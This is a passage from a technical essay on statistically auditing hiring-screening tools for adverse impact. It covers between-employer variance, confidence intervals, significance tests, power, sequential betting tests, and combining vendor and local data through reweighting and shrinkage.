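| Employer 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 standard deviations | 58% | 52% | 0.90 |
| Employer 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 standard deviations | 20% | 13% | 0.63 |

The test is equally useful to both employers, but only the first has a selection-rate ratio above the four-fifths threshold. Sackett and colleagues report group differences separately from validity for each selection method, which makes sense because neither can be calculated from the other.

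So only part of Schmidt and Hunter's argument applies to a vendor's fairness results. Chance does make employers' impact ratios look more different than they are, but evidence about validity can't show whether the differences that remain after accounting for chance are small.

### Separating real differences from chance

A vendor with results from several employers can estimate the real spread with a subtraction:

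$$\text{real variance} = \text{observed variance} - \text{average sampling variance}$$

The observed variance is how much the measured ratios differ from one employer to another. The sampling variance is how much they would differ by luck alone. It is easiest to work with the natural logarithm of each ratio, because its sampling variance has a simple formula. If *a* of *n<sub>A</sub>* applicants in group A pass, and *b* of *n<sub>B</sub>* in group B, it is approximately:

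$$\text{sampling variance} = \left(\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n_A}\right)+\left(\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{n_B}\right)$$

Suppose six employers use the same tool, and each has 200 applicants from each group:

| Employer | Group A passed | Group B passed | Ratio (B ÷ A) | Log of ratio | Sampling variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 124 | 118 | 0.95 | −0.050 | 0.0065 |
| 2 | 116 | 92 | 0.79 | −0.232 | 0.0095 |
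| 3 | 120 | 110 | 0.92 | −0.087 | 0.0074 |
| 4 | 130 | 88 | 0.68 | −0.390 | 0.0091 |
| 5 | 112 | 116 | 1.04 | 0.035 | 0.0075 |
| 6 | 118 | 104 | 0.88 | −0.126 | 0.0081 |

1. The average log is −0.142, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.87.
2. The variance of the six logs is 0.0226.
3. The average sampling variance is 0.0080.
4. The real variance is 0.0226 − 0.0080 = 0.0146, and its square root is 0.12.

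Chance therefore accounts for about a third of the observed variance. The 0.12 means true ratios typically differ from 0.87 by around 12%. If the logs of the true ratios follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of employers have a true ratio between 0.77 and 0.98, and about a quarter are below 0.80.

Six employers are too few to estimate this variation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.12 runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.36, so group results could be nearly identical across employers or very different. A vendor with 100 clients already has the data for a much more precise estimate.

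The number of applicants at each employer also matters. If each of the six had only 60 applicants, split equally between the groups, the average sampling variance would be about 0.05. With the same ratios, the subtraction would give a negative number, which analysts treat as zero. In that case the samples would be too small to detect a real spread, and a vendor shouldn't present the zero as proof that all employers get the same result.

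The analyst should divide by the same group's rate for every employer. If the analyst divides by the rate of whichever group did best at each employer, no ratio can exceed 1, and the formula no longer describes the effect of chance correctly.

For the model from university A, subtracting chance variation in the same way lowers the standard deviation of the four gaps from 0.16 to about 0.11. More than half of the observed variance was noise, but a meaningful difference between universities seems to remain. The subtraction doesn't remove the upward bias in small samples, so even 0.11 may be too high.

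A vendor could also check whether the differences repeat by calculating each employer's ratio separately for two years, or for two random halves of that employer's applicants. Real differences between employers should show up both times, unlike differences due to chance. Random halves are the cleaner test of chance, because an employer's true ratio may change from one year to the next.

### How much large employers differ in their own decisions

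The best estimate of how much hiring varies between employers comes from an experiment that tested employers' responses to applications, not a vendor's tool. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and usually sent four pairs of applications per job. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers recorded whether the employer made contact within 30 days.

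Employers contacted about 24% of applicants overall, and Black names reduced the chance of contact by an average of 2.1 percentage points. After subtracting sampling variance, the researchers found that this gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, almost as large as the average gap. Chance is very unlikely to explain this variation, because a standard test for differences between companies gave a statistic of 276.5, when about 107 would be expected if the gap were the same at every company. The differences also persisted when the researchers compared separate waves of applications or separate states.

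The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost by Black applicants. If all companies had the same gap and received the same number of applications, any fifth of them would account for a fifth of the losses.

Men and women were about equally likely to hear back overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between men's and women's response rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

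Industry explained roughly half of the variation between companies for both race and sex, while location explained little. If screening tools follow the same pattern, a vendor's results from other retailers would be more useful to a retailer than results from other kinds of business in the same state. But the census results suggest that location does matter, so an employer should ask for results by both industry and location.

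Kline and colleagues also measured how much the log of the Black-to-White contact ratio varied among the 103 companies that contacted at least 3% of applicants. The average was −0.085, which is a ratio of about 0.92, and the standard deviation of the true values was 0.084. Suppose a vendor's tool had a typical ratio of 0.90 and the same spread. If the log ratios followed a bell curve, about 8% of employers would have a true ratio below 0.80. The spread is uncertain, however. Raising it by one standard error would increase the 8% to about 16%, and lowering it by one would reduce it to about 1%.

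A tool's spread could be larger or smaller than this. The experiment gave Black and White applicants similar qualifications on average, but real applicant pools differ, which would add to the spread. A single tool with fixed settings, however, would remove some of the differences between recruiters. Some of the companies may also have used screening software. Contact gaps varied little between the platforms that hosted the companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues think algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences they found.

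An employer that knows the spread still doesn't know where its own results fall within it. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, tried to grade 97 of the companies individually. Firms with the worst grade had an average contact gap of 24%, compared with 3% for those with the best. But the grades had an expected correlation of only 0.21 with the companies' true ranking, or 0.32 when the researchers also used information about industry. The researchers had sent up to 1,000 applications to each company, more than twice as many as the employer with 400 applicants receives in a year.

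## Testing the tool on a small number of local applicants

An employer with 400 applicants a year shouldn't expect a precise answer from its own data, but a local test is still worth running. It covers the employer's own applicants, the cut-off it applies and the version of the tool it uses, and it can catch a severe problem. With so few people, though, it's easy to mistake a chance difference for a fault in the tool, or to take the lack of a clear difference as proof of fairness.

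### Decisions to make before seeing any results

The employer should write down its choices before it looks at any pass rates:

- the measure, such as group B's selection rate divided by group A's
- the groups, with a comparison group that stays the same whichever group does best
- the cut-off recruiters will actually use, and the tool's version and settings
- the period, and what to do with incomplete or repeated applications
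- the result that would lead it to pause the tool, question the vendor or collect more data.

These choices matter more when there are few applicants. Suppose one job has 60 applicants, and the tool passes 24 of 45 from group A and 6 of 15 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.75. An employer that disliked this ratio could keep the job open until one more person from group B applied and passed, and then report 0.82.

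### Scoring past applicants before launch

An employer that has kept old applications can test the tool on them before using it in hiring decisions. It sets up the tool as it plans to use it, scores everyone who applied in the last few years, and compares pass rates between groups. This provides more data at once than testing only new applicants, and nobody loses a job if the result is bad.

Testing a tool on past applications works for a résumé screener but not for a tool like pymetrics, because past applicants never played its games. If the vendor trained the tool on some of the employer's old applications, the test should use different ones, since a model can behave differently on records it was trained on. Next year's applicants may also differ from past ones.

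A recent audit resembles this approach but may not be an example of it. The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) published results based on 95,715 of its own application records from June 2025 to April 2026. It had not yet deployed the tool. Asian applicants had the lowest impact ratio, 0.81. They passed at 70.3%, compared with 86.2% for the group with the highest pass rate.

The summary describes the data as sex, race and "the outcome indicating whether the application passed". It doesn't state whether that outcome came from the tool rescoring old applications or from PwC's earlier process. If the tool rescored them, the 0.81 is a useful forecast for PwC's own applicants; otherwise, it describes the earlier process and is no evidence about the tool. PwC also removed incomplete applications and those flagged for manual review, without reporting how many it removed from each group. Anyone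 reporting a test like this should state what produced each pass and how many applicants were excluded.

### Calculating the ratio and its interval

A ratio from a small sample needs a confidence interval, which is a range of true values reasonably consistent with the data. The usual formula builds on the sampling variance from the comparison of six employers. If *a* of *n<sub>A</sub>* applicants in group A pass and *b* of *n<sub>B</sub>* in group B, the 95% interval is approximately:

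$$\frac{b/n_B}{a/n_A} \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{n_B}}\right)$$

For the job with 60 applicants:

1. The ratio is 40%/53.3% = 0.75.
2. The sum under the square root is 0.019 for group A plus 0.100 for group B, or 0.119. Its square root is 0.346.
3. The multiplier is exp(1.96 × 0.346), or 1.97.
4. Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by 1.97 gives an interval of 0.38 to 1.48.

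The true ratio could therefore be the vendor's 0.90, 1.0 (equal pass rates), or far below the four-fifths threshold. If one more of the 15 group B applicants had passed, the observed ratio would have been 0.88.

Those 15 people account for most of the uncertainty. Even with an unlimited number of group A applicants, the interval would narrow only to 0.40–1.39. An employer planning a test should therefore check the size of its smallest group before the total number of applicants.

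Suppose 150 of 300 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B pass over the whole year. The ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's is 0.80, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.04. This calculation treats the year's jobs as one pool, so if pass rates differ much between jobs, the employer should use the Mantel-Haenszel method instead. Rescoring three years of similar applicants would narrow the interval to 0.69 to 0.93. In the PwC data, with 41,715 Asian applicants, the interval is 0.80 to 0.83.

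The formula is only approximate when few people pass, and it fails if nobody in a group passes. The employer should always report the counts as well.

### How often the four-fifths rule raises a false alarm

Suppose the tool is perfectly even-handed in the small job, and every applicant has a 50% chance of passing. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible results shows how often the ratio would still fall below 0.8:

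| Sample | True pass rate in both groups | Group B appears disadvantaged | Either group appears disadvantaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 in group A, 15 in group B | 50% | 24% | 45% |
| 45 in group A, 15 in group B | 20% | 37% | 71% |
| 300 in group A, 100 in group B | 50% | 3% | 6% |

With 60 applicants, the rule alone is close to useless. If an employer checked six jobs of this size, and the true pass rate was 50% for both groups in each, it would have an 81% chance of seeing at least one false alarm about group B. The rule also misses real problems. If the true pass rates in one of these jobs were 53.3% for group A and 40% for group B, the measured ratio would still be 0.8 or higher roughly four times in ten.

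In *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated hiring and found that the 4/5ths rule often signalled adverse impact when the groups had no underlying difference. Adding a significance test removed many of these false alarms.

In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024), Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. At both firms, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. The larger firm's gap is more meaningful, as Raghavan and Kim say, but 100 people per group is still a small sample for this purpose, and the gap isn't statistically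 significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.10).

### Choosing a significance test

The three most common tests all measure how surprising the gap would be if both groups had the same chance of passing, but they can give different results.

The **z-test** divides the gap by its standard error, using the overall pass rate *p̄*:

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}} = \frac{0.133}{0.149} = 0.89$$

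A bell curve then gives a p-value of 0.37.

**Fisher's exact test** doesn't need a bell curve. It keeps the number of passes fixed at 30 and calculates how often each split between the groups would occur if those passes were handed out at random among the 60 applicants. Group B would get six or fewer 27.6% of the time. Doubling this to allow for equally large gaps in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.55.

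The **mid-p version** counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. The textbook extract *mid P values* credits this definition to the statistician H. O. Lancaster. Group B would get exactly six passes 16.0% of the time, so counting only half of that lowers the one-sided figure from 27.6% to 19.6%. Doubling this gives a p-value of 0.39.

None of these results is close to significant, so here the choice of test doesn't matter. It would matter if group B had two fewer passes and group A two more:

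| | 24 of 45 and 6 of 15 | 26 of 45 and 4 of 15 | 150 of 300 and 40 of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| p-value, z-test | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| p-value, Fisher's exact test | 0.55 | 0.072 | 0.105 |
| p-value, mid-p | 0.39 | 0.043 | 0.084 |

In the middle column, the z-test and the mid-p version give a significant result at the 5% level, but Fisher's test doesn't. They differ because the number of passes must be a whole number, so no cutoff gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. With 30 passes in total, Fisher's test is significant only if group B gets at most 3 or at least 12 of them, which happens 1.5% of the time with an even-handed tool. The other two tests are also significant at 4 and 11, which raises the false-alarm rate to 7.2%. Fisher's test always keeps that rate at or below 5%.

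Fisher's exact test is cautious, which makes it worse at finding real differences. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, advise against it for this reason and found that the z-test did reasonably well unless samples were extremely small. Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, found that the mid-p version beat Fisher's test across a wide range of realistic conditions. It also controlled false alarms better than the z-test in very small samples, though it was sometimes slightly worse at detecting differences.

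The mid-p version is therefore a sensible default for one job, and either it or the z-test will do for a full year's data. Regulators may choose differently. According to DCI Consulting, the US agency that oversees federal contractors uses Fisher's test for samples under 30 with fewer than five people in each subgroup. Perhaps most importantly, Collins and Morris concluded that significance testing had limited value in small samples because every test they tried was likely to miss real differences.

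### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "fair"

The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}+0.84\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}\right)^2}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

If the true pass rates are 50% and 40%, the test needs about 390 people per group. If group A is three times the size of group B, as it is at this employer, the test needs about 780 people from group A and 260 from group B. Getting that many applicants would take more than two and a half years.

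With one year's applicants, a z-test has only a 41% chance of detecting this difference, and in the job with 60 applicants the chance is about 10%. An employer that ran the test on that smaller job and reported "no significant difference" would probably have reported the same if the tool's true ratio were 0.80.

An employer that finds no problem can also use statistical power to report how large a problem it would probably have detected. If group A's true pass rate is 50%, the employer would have an 80% chance of detecting a problem from the year's data only if group B's true rate were about 34% or lower, a ratio of 0.68. So the employer can fairly say that it would probably have noticed a ratio below 0.68 but can't rule out a smaller problem.

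Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recommend thinking about medical audits in a similar way. They point out that a clean result could mean there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small, and that the printed output looks the same in each case. In their tests on synthetic patients, the number of significant results correlated more strongly with a gap's size relative to the smallest detectable gap (rank correlation 0.78) than with its raw size (0.56).

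Some newer methods can still lead to this mistake. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate confidence intervals without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. In the paper's simulations, these intervals were more reliable than those from repeated resampling and much quicker to compute. But the procedure is to "issue a certificate of fairness" if the interval for the gap includes zero. Under that rule, both the small job and the full year would earn a certificate, and an employer that tested fewer people would get one more easily.

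Good evidence of fairness should include an interval narrow enough to exclude a serious problem. The employer could, for example, require the whole 95% interval for the impact ratio to be above 0.80. If the true pass rates were 60% and 54%, a ratio of 0.90, the employer would need about 860 people per group for the tool to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard. If group A had three times as many applicants as group B, the employer would need about 2,430 people in total, or six years of applicants. If both groups truly passed at 60%, 210 people per group would be enough for the same chance.

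A small employer can therefore hope to detect a bad tool, but it usually can't confirm a vendor's 0.90 on its own.

### Small groups and the largest gap

An employer that divides its applicants by race and sex will have many small groups, and the one with the lowest pass rate will attract attention. Suppose there are seven groups of 20 people, each with a true pass rate of 50%. On average, chance alone will make the highest observed pass rate about 65% and the lowest about 35%. The lowest impact ratio will typically be around 0.54, even though the tool treats every group the same.

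Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested several common measures of the gaps between groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest. In simulations, all of them overstated the gaps on average, and the error grew as the researchers split 5,000 people into more groups. The researchers recommend estimating the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance would produce, as in the earlier calculation for six employers.

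The researchers also found a problem with the bootstrap, a popular way of calculating intervals. It draws new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and repeats the calculation on each one. Each new sample contains the chance variation in the original data and adds some of its own, so subtracting chance variation once isn't enough. In a simulation of 100 equally treated groups of 50 people, the standard 95% bootstrap interval for the variance missed the true value in all 1,000 runs, even with one subtraction. After they corrected for both sources of chance variation, the interval contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

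The correction changed the conclusion on real data too. For a model that predicted income from census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in the true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

This method estimates how much groups differ overall, so it can't identify which group has a problem. To find that group, the employer has to test each one and correct for the number of tests, for example with the Benjamini-Hochberg method.

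*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes one procedure for testing both large and small groups. The analyst counts the people who passed and failed, both in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, the procedure uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a range of possible pass rates and updates it with the data. The employer's yearly figures qualify for the large-sample test because their smallest count is 40. The small job's smallest count is 6, so it needs the Bayesian calculation.

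The Bayesian calculation also gives the probability that the true ratio is below 0.8, which a p-value does not. If every pass rate is equally plausible at the start, that probability is about 55% for the small job's data and about 49% for the yearly data, so neither tells the employer much about whether the true ratio is below 0.8. These probabilities depend on the starting assumption, and the vendor's results could supply a better one.

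Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If a tool rejects 90% of applicants overall, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to show a disadvantage, even if the tool rejects all of them. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants therefore can't learn anything from this test about a group of 20. If the tool rejects half of applicants overall, a group of ten is large enough, but the result is significant only if the tool rejects at least nine of them.

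### Checking again as applicants arrive

An employer with a small sample can collect more data and test again, but each ordinary significance test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the employer tests its accumulated data at the 5% level every quarter, an even-handed tool has about a 13% chance of failing at least once in the first year and about a 25% chance over five years.

To limit false alarms from repeated testing, an employer can fix the date of a single test in advance. Alternatively, it can use a stricter threshold for each test, such as 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% but makes later tests very weak.

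Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that an employer can check after every applicant. It works like a bet against the claim that the groups have equal pass rates:

1. Start with an imaginary $1.
2. Before seeing the next result, choose a bet *λ*, say 0.2.
3. Take one applicant from each group, and set *Y* to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then update the money:

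$$\text{new wealth} = \text{old wealth} \times \left[1+\lambda\,(Y_A-Y_B)\right]$$

4. Stop and declare a difference if the money ever reaches $20.

With a bet of 0.2, the money grows by 20% when only the group A applicant passes and shrinks by 20% when only the group B applicant does. If both pass or both fail, the amount stays the same. When the groups have equal pass rates, gains and losses are equally likely, so the expected amount stays at $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the employer checks the results.

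This protection makes the test slower. If the true pass rates are 50% and 40%, the best fixed bet is 0.2, and reaching $20 takes about 300 pairs on average. With 100 group B applicants a year, that is about three years. A severe disparity would show up much sooner. With the same bet, 17 pairs in a row in which only the group A applicant passed would be enough to reach $20.

The employer doesn't know the best bet in advance. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), which explains the same approach for medical trials, compares choosing the bet to choosing a sample size, because both depend on the difference the researcher expects. Chugg and colleagues instead adjust the bet automatically using past results. In their experiments on credit, census and insurance data, repeating ordinary tests without a correction raised far too many false alarms. The betting test usually found real differences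 sooner than ordinary tests with a stricter threshold each time.

In hiring, the method can compare the average for several group A applicants with the result for one group B applicant, which makes use of the extra data when group A is larger. It can ignore gaps smaller than a chosen tolerance. It can also detect when a tool becomes unfair after an update, provided the gap lasts long enough. To test the four-fifths line rather than equality, the employer can replace *Y<sub>A</sub>* − *Y<sub>B</sub>* with 0.8*Y<sub>A</sub>* − *Y<sub>B</sub>* and keep the bet between 0 and 1. Each comparison should be between applicants for the same job, to avoid Simpson's paradox.

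An employer shouldn't simply copy a vendor's alarm settings. Roy and colleagues tested a different monitoring method, which adds up deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on which synthetic group of patients they had drawn than on the disease, so a threshold that worked well for one group could fail for another.

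### What performance data can add

Everything so far concerns who passes. Error rates are harder to test, because the employer sees job performance only for the people it hires.

Suppose the employer hires 20 of the year's 190 passing applicants, 16 from group A and 4 from group B. A year later, 12 of the group A hires (75%) and 2 of the group B hires (50%) are doing well. The difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.55).

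Twenty hires are also too few to tell whether the scores predict performance at all. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 with 80% power takes about 85 people. If the employer hires only from the top half of scores, range restriction lowers the correlation among hires to about 0.19, which takes about 220 people to detect.

Performance data can still support a test of differential prediction, which asks whether people with the same score perform equally well whichever group they belong to. The analyst fits this equation to the employees' scores and performance ratings, with *G* equal to 1 for group B and 0 for group A:

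$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{score} + \beta_2\,G + \beta_3\,(\text{score}\times G)$$

If *β*<sub>2</sub> and *β*<sub>3</sub> are both zero, a score predicts the same performance in either group. If *β*<sub>3</sub> is zero and *β*<sub>2</sub> is positive, employees from group B do better than employees from group A with the same score. The tool then underrates group B, so a shared cut-off is too strict for that group. If *β*<sub>3</sub> isn't zero, the score predicts performance more strongly in one group than in the other.

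Range restriction distorts the line relating scores to ratings less than it distorts their correlation. Hiring only people with high scores removes the lower part of the line but doesn't change the slope of the rest. The employer can therefore learn whether the tool is fair among people who scored above the cut-off, but has to guess whether it is fair among those below.

This test works only if the score was the main reason for hiring. If interviewers demanded more of applicants from group B, those who got through would be unusually good, and the test would wrongly suggest that the tool had scored them too low. Biased performance ratings cause the opposite problem. If managers underrate group B's work, the test can fail to detect that the tool's scores for group B are also too low.

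The numbers are again too small for one employer. With 16 hires in one group and 4 in the other, the test has 80% power only if their performance differs by about 1.6 standard deviations, a very large difference. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with the same power, the employer would need roughly 545 hires, which would take 27 years at this rate. A vendor with many clients could run the test much sooner, if the clients agree on what good performance means.

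To learn about the applicants the tool rejects, the employer has to move some of them forward anyway. If it interviewed a random tenth of the 210 rejected each year, it would meet 21 people, about six of them from group B. Six is far too few to estimate an error rate, but if several of them were excellent candidates, the employer would have good reason to question the vendor.

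## Combining the vendor's data with local data

An employer with 400 applicants has too few people to confirm a vendor's ratio of 0.90, and the vendor's thousands of records come from people who applied elsewhere. The employer can use both sets of data through reweighting or shrinkage. Reweighting changes how much each of the vendor's records counts, so that their mix matches the employer's applicants. Shrinkage moves the employer's noisy ratio towards the average for the vendor's other clients.

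### Reweighting the vendor's records

In reweighting, a vendor record counts for more if that type of applicant is more common at the employer. The weight for type *x* in group *g* is:

$$w_g(x) = \frac{\text{share of type } x \text{ in the employer's group } g}{\text{share of type } x \text{ in the vendor's group } g}$$

Take the tool that passes 30% of junior and 70% of senior applicants. Half of each group is senior in the vendor's pool, but at the employer 70% of group A and 30% of group B are senior. If the vendor has 1,000 records from each group, the calculation is:

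| | Passed in vendor's records | Weight | Weighted passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, senior | 350 of 500 | 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 | 490 |
| Group A, junior | 150 of 500 | 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 | 90 |
| Group B, senior | 350 of 500 | 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 | 210 |
| Group B, junior | 150 of 500 | 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 | 210 |

The weights in each group still add up to 1,000, so the selection rates are 58% and 42%. Their ratio is 0.72 instead of the vendor's 1.00.

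Because there are so few types of applicant, the vendor can supply this table without sharing anyone's record. When there are dozens of features, analysts usually train a model to tell the two pools apart and give the most weight to vendor records that look like the employer's. Pfohl and colleagues use this kind of weighting to compare groups within one dataset.

An employer that can run the tool on its old applications doesn't need reweighting, because it can count who passes. The method is more useful for a tool like pymetrics, which can't score old applications. But the employer needs enough applicants to estimate its own mix. If 5 of the 15 group B applicants for one job are senior, the 95% interval for the true share is about 12% to 62%. Even if group A's 58% is right, the forecast ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.94. Adding several years of applications for similar jobs would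 narrow this range.

### Unrecorded differences and scarce records

Reweighting corrects only for differences that both the vendor and the employer recorded. Suppose the vendor kept applicants' education but not their seniority, and the mix of education levels is the same in both pools. Every weight is then 1, and the reweighted ratio stays at 1.00 although the employer's true ratio is 0.72. The employer can't detect this error from the calculation, but might detect it with a local test if the result differs from the reweighted figure by more than chance would explain.

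The vendor may also have too few records of the right kind. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

In the example above, reweighting reduces each group's effective sample size only slightly, from 1,000 to about 862. But suppose the vendor has 500 group B records, only 10 of them from junior applicants, and 60% of the employer's group B applicants are junior. Each junior record then gets a weight of 30 and each senior one about 0.4, which reduces the effective sample size to about 28. If four of the ten junior applicants had passed instead of three, group B's reweighted selection rate would be six percentage points higher.

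Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights to reduce noise in the ratio, but then the reweighted pool no longer matches the employer's. An employer that receives a reweighted ratio should ask for the effective sample size in each group, and for the ratio with and without any cap.

### Shrinking the local ratio towards the average

Shrinkage treats the employer as one of many. The true log ratios of the vendor's clients have an average and a standard deviation *τ*, the between-employer spread, which the vendor can estimate by subtracting chance variation. The employer's own log ratio has a sampling variance *s²*. The combined estimate is a weighted average:

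$$\text{combined} = k \times \text{local log ratio} + (1-k) \times \text{average log ratio}, \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

The weight *k* on the local result rises with the number of local applicants and with the spread in results across employers. If employers differ a lot, the average is weak evidence about any one of them.

Suppose the vendor's average ratio is 0.90 and the spread is 0.10. For the job with 60 applicants, where the tool passed 24 of 45 from group A and 6 of 15 from group B:

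1. The sampling variance is 0.119, so *k* is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.119), or 0.077.
2. The log of the local 0.75 is −0.288, and the log of 0.90 is −0.105. The combined log is 0.077 × (−0.288) + 0.923 × (−0.105) = −0.119, which is a ratio of 0.89.
3. The standard error is *s*√*k*, or 0.096. This gives a 95% interval of 0.74 to 1.07.

The year's 400 applicants, with a local ratio of 0.80, get more weight. A larger spread changes both results:

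| Local data | Spread | Weight on local result | Combined ratio | 95% interval | Chance that the true ratio is below 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 applicants, ratio 0.75 | 0.10 | 8% | 0.89 | 0.74 to 1.07 | 14% |
| 60 applicants, ratio 0.75 | 0.30 | 43% | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.30 | 43% |
| 400 applicants, ratio 0.80 | 0.10 | 35% | 0.86 | 0.74 to 1.01 | 17% |
| 400 applicants, ratio 0.80 | 0.30 | 83% | 0.82 | 0.64 to 1.04 | 44% |

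When the Bayesian calculation used no information from other employers, the chance of a true ratio below 0.80 was about 55% for the small job and 49% for the year. A vendor average of 0.90 with a small spread is therefore quite reassuring, but nearly all of that reassurance comes from the vendor's data. With a spread of 0.10 and no local applicants, the interval would be 0.74 to 1.09, so the 60 applicants hardly narrow it. Shrinkage produces an estimate even for groups too small for a significance test, but that estimate is based mostly on other employers' applicants.

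More clients wouldn't narrow the interval much either. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024) makes this point about medical models, using the same measure of accuracy as the study of four universities. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.05 across settings, a 95% prediction interval for a new setting extends at least 0.1 in either direction, however many earlier studies there are. The usual methods greatly understate this uncertainty.

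### When the spread is unknown or the employer is unusual

The biggest practical problem is that vendors rarely publish the spread, and even a vendor that calculates it may have only an imprecise estimate. In the earlier example with six employers, the interval for the spread ran from 0.03 to 0.36. If the spread is 0.03, the small job's combined ratio is 0.90 and the chance that its true ratio is below 0.80 is practically zero. If the spread is 0.36, the combined ratio is 0.82 and the chance is 46%. An employer without a reliable estimate of the spread should calculate the result for several plausible values. If those results lead to different decisions, the employer should report that rather than pick one value.

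Shrinkage can also hide an unusual employer. Suppose the tool passes 150 of 300 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. The local ratio is 0.60, and a z-test gives a p-value of about 0.0005. With a spread of 0.10, the combined ratio is 0.81, just above the four-fifths line, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.95. If this employer's true ratio is 0.60, the local estimate was correct and shrinkage moved it above the line.

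Shrinkage can hide a serious fairness problem at one employer and still make estimates more accurate on average, because most extreme results are partly due to chance. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) notes that shrinkage reduces total error across many problems but can compromise valid inference for any single one. A vendor that wants good estimates for all its clients may be happy with that trade-off, but a client with a serious fairness problem shouldn't be.

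Before shrinking, the employer should therefore check how surprising its result is:

$$z = \frac{\text{local log ratio} - \text{average log ratio}}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

A ratio of 0.60 gives a *z* of −2.1. Only about 3% of employers should get a result that far from the average in either direction, so this employer has good reason to investigate and to report its local ratio beside the combined one. The year's original ratio of 0.80 gives a *z* of −0.7, which is unremarkable.

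Shrinking an employer's estimate towards the average for its industry, rather than for all employers, also helps. In the experiment with fictitious applications, industry explained about half of the variation between companies. If the same were true of a tool, a spread of 0.10 around the overall average would fall to about 0.07 around the industry average.

The employer can also combine the two methods by shrinking its local ratio towards the vendor's reweighted ratio. Suppose the vendor's raw ratio is 0.93, but reweighting to the employer's mostly junior applicants lowers it to 0.79. If the local ratio is 0.80 from 400 applicants and the spread is 0.10, shrinking towards the raw ratio gives 0.88, and shrinking towards the reweighted ratio gives 0.79. When shrinking towards the reweighted ratio, the spread should describe how far clients' true ratios differ from their own reweighted forecasts.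 These differences may be smaller than those from the overall average.

### Evidence on accuracy

Newman, Jacobs and Bartram (2007), in *Choosing the Best Method for Local Validity Estimation*, compare three ways to estimate a hiring test's validity for one employer, which are a local study, a pooled average of outside studies, and a Bayesian combination of the two. They also consider adverse impact.

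The shrinkage formula indicates when the vendor's average or the local result is likely to be more accurate. The vendor's average typically misses an employer's true log ratio by about the spread, *τ*, and the local result misses it by about *s*, which is 0.35 for the small job and 0.14 for the year. With a spread of 0.10, the vendor's average is more accurate than either local result. With a spread of 0.30, it is still more accurate than the small job's result but less accurate than the year's. Combining the vendor's average with a local result is more accurate than using either alone, at least if the value used for the spread is right.

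*Updating meta-analytic research findings* argues that Bayesian methods give new studies far too much weight relative to earlier ones. It compares these methods with adding the new study to the old ones and recalculating the average. Here that would mean adding 400 applicants to the vendor's many thousands, which would leave the ratio at about 0.90 however those 400 fared. I think recalculating is the right way to update an estimate of the average employer's ratio. But this employer wants to know its own ratio. If employers really differ, its own data deserve the extra weight, though the objection is sound if they hardly differ.

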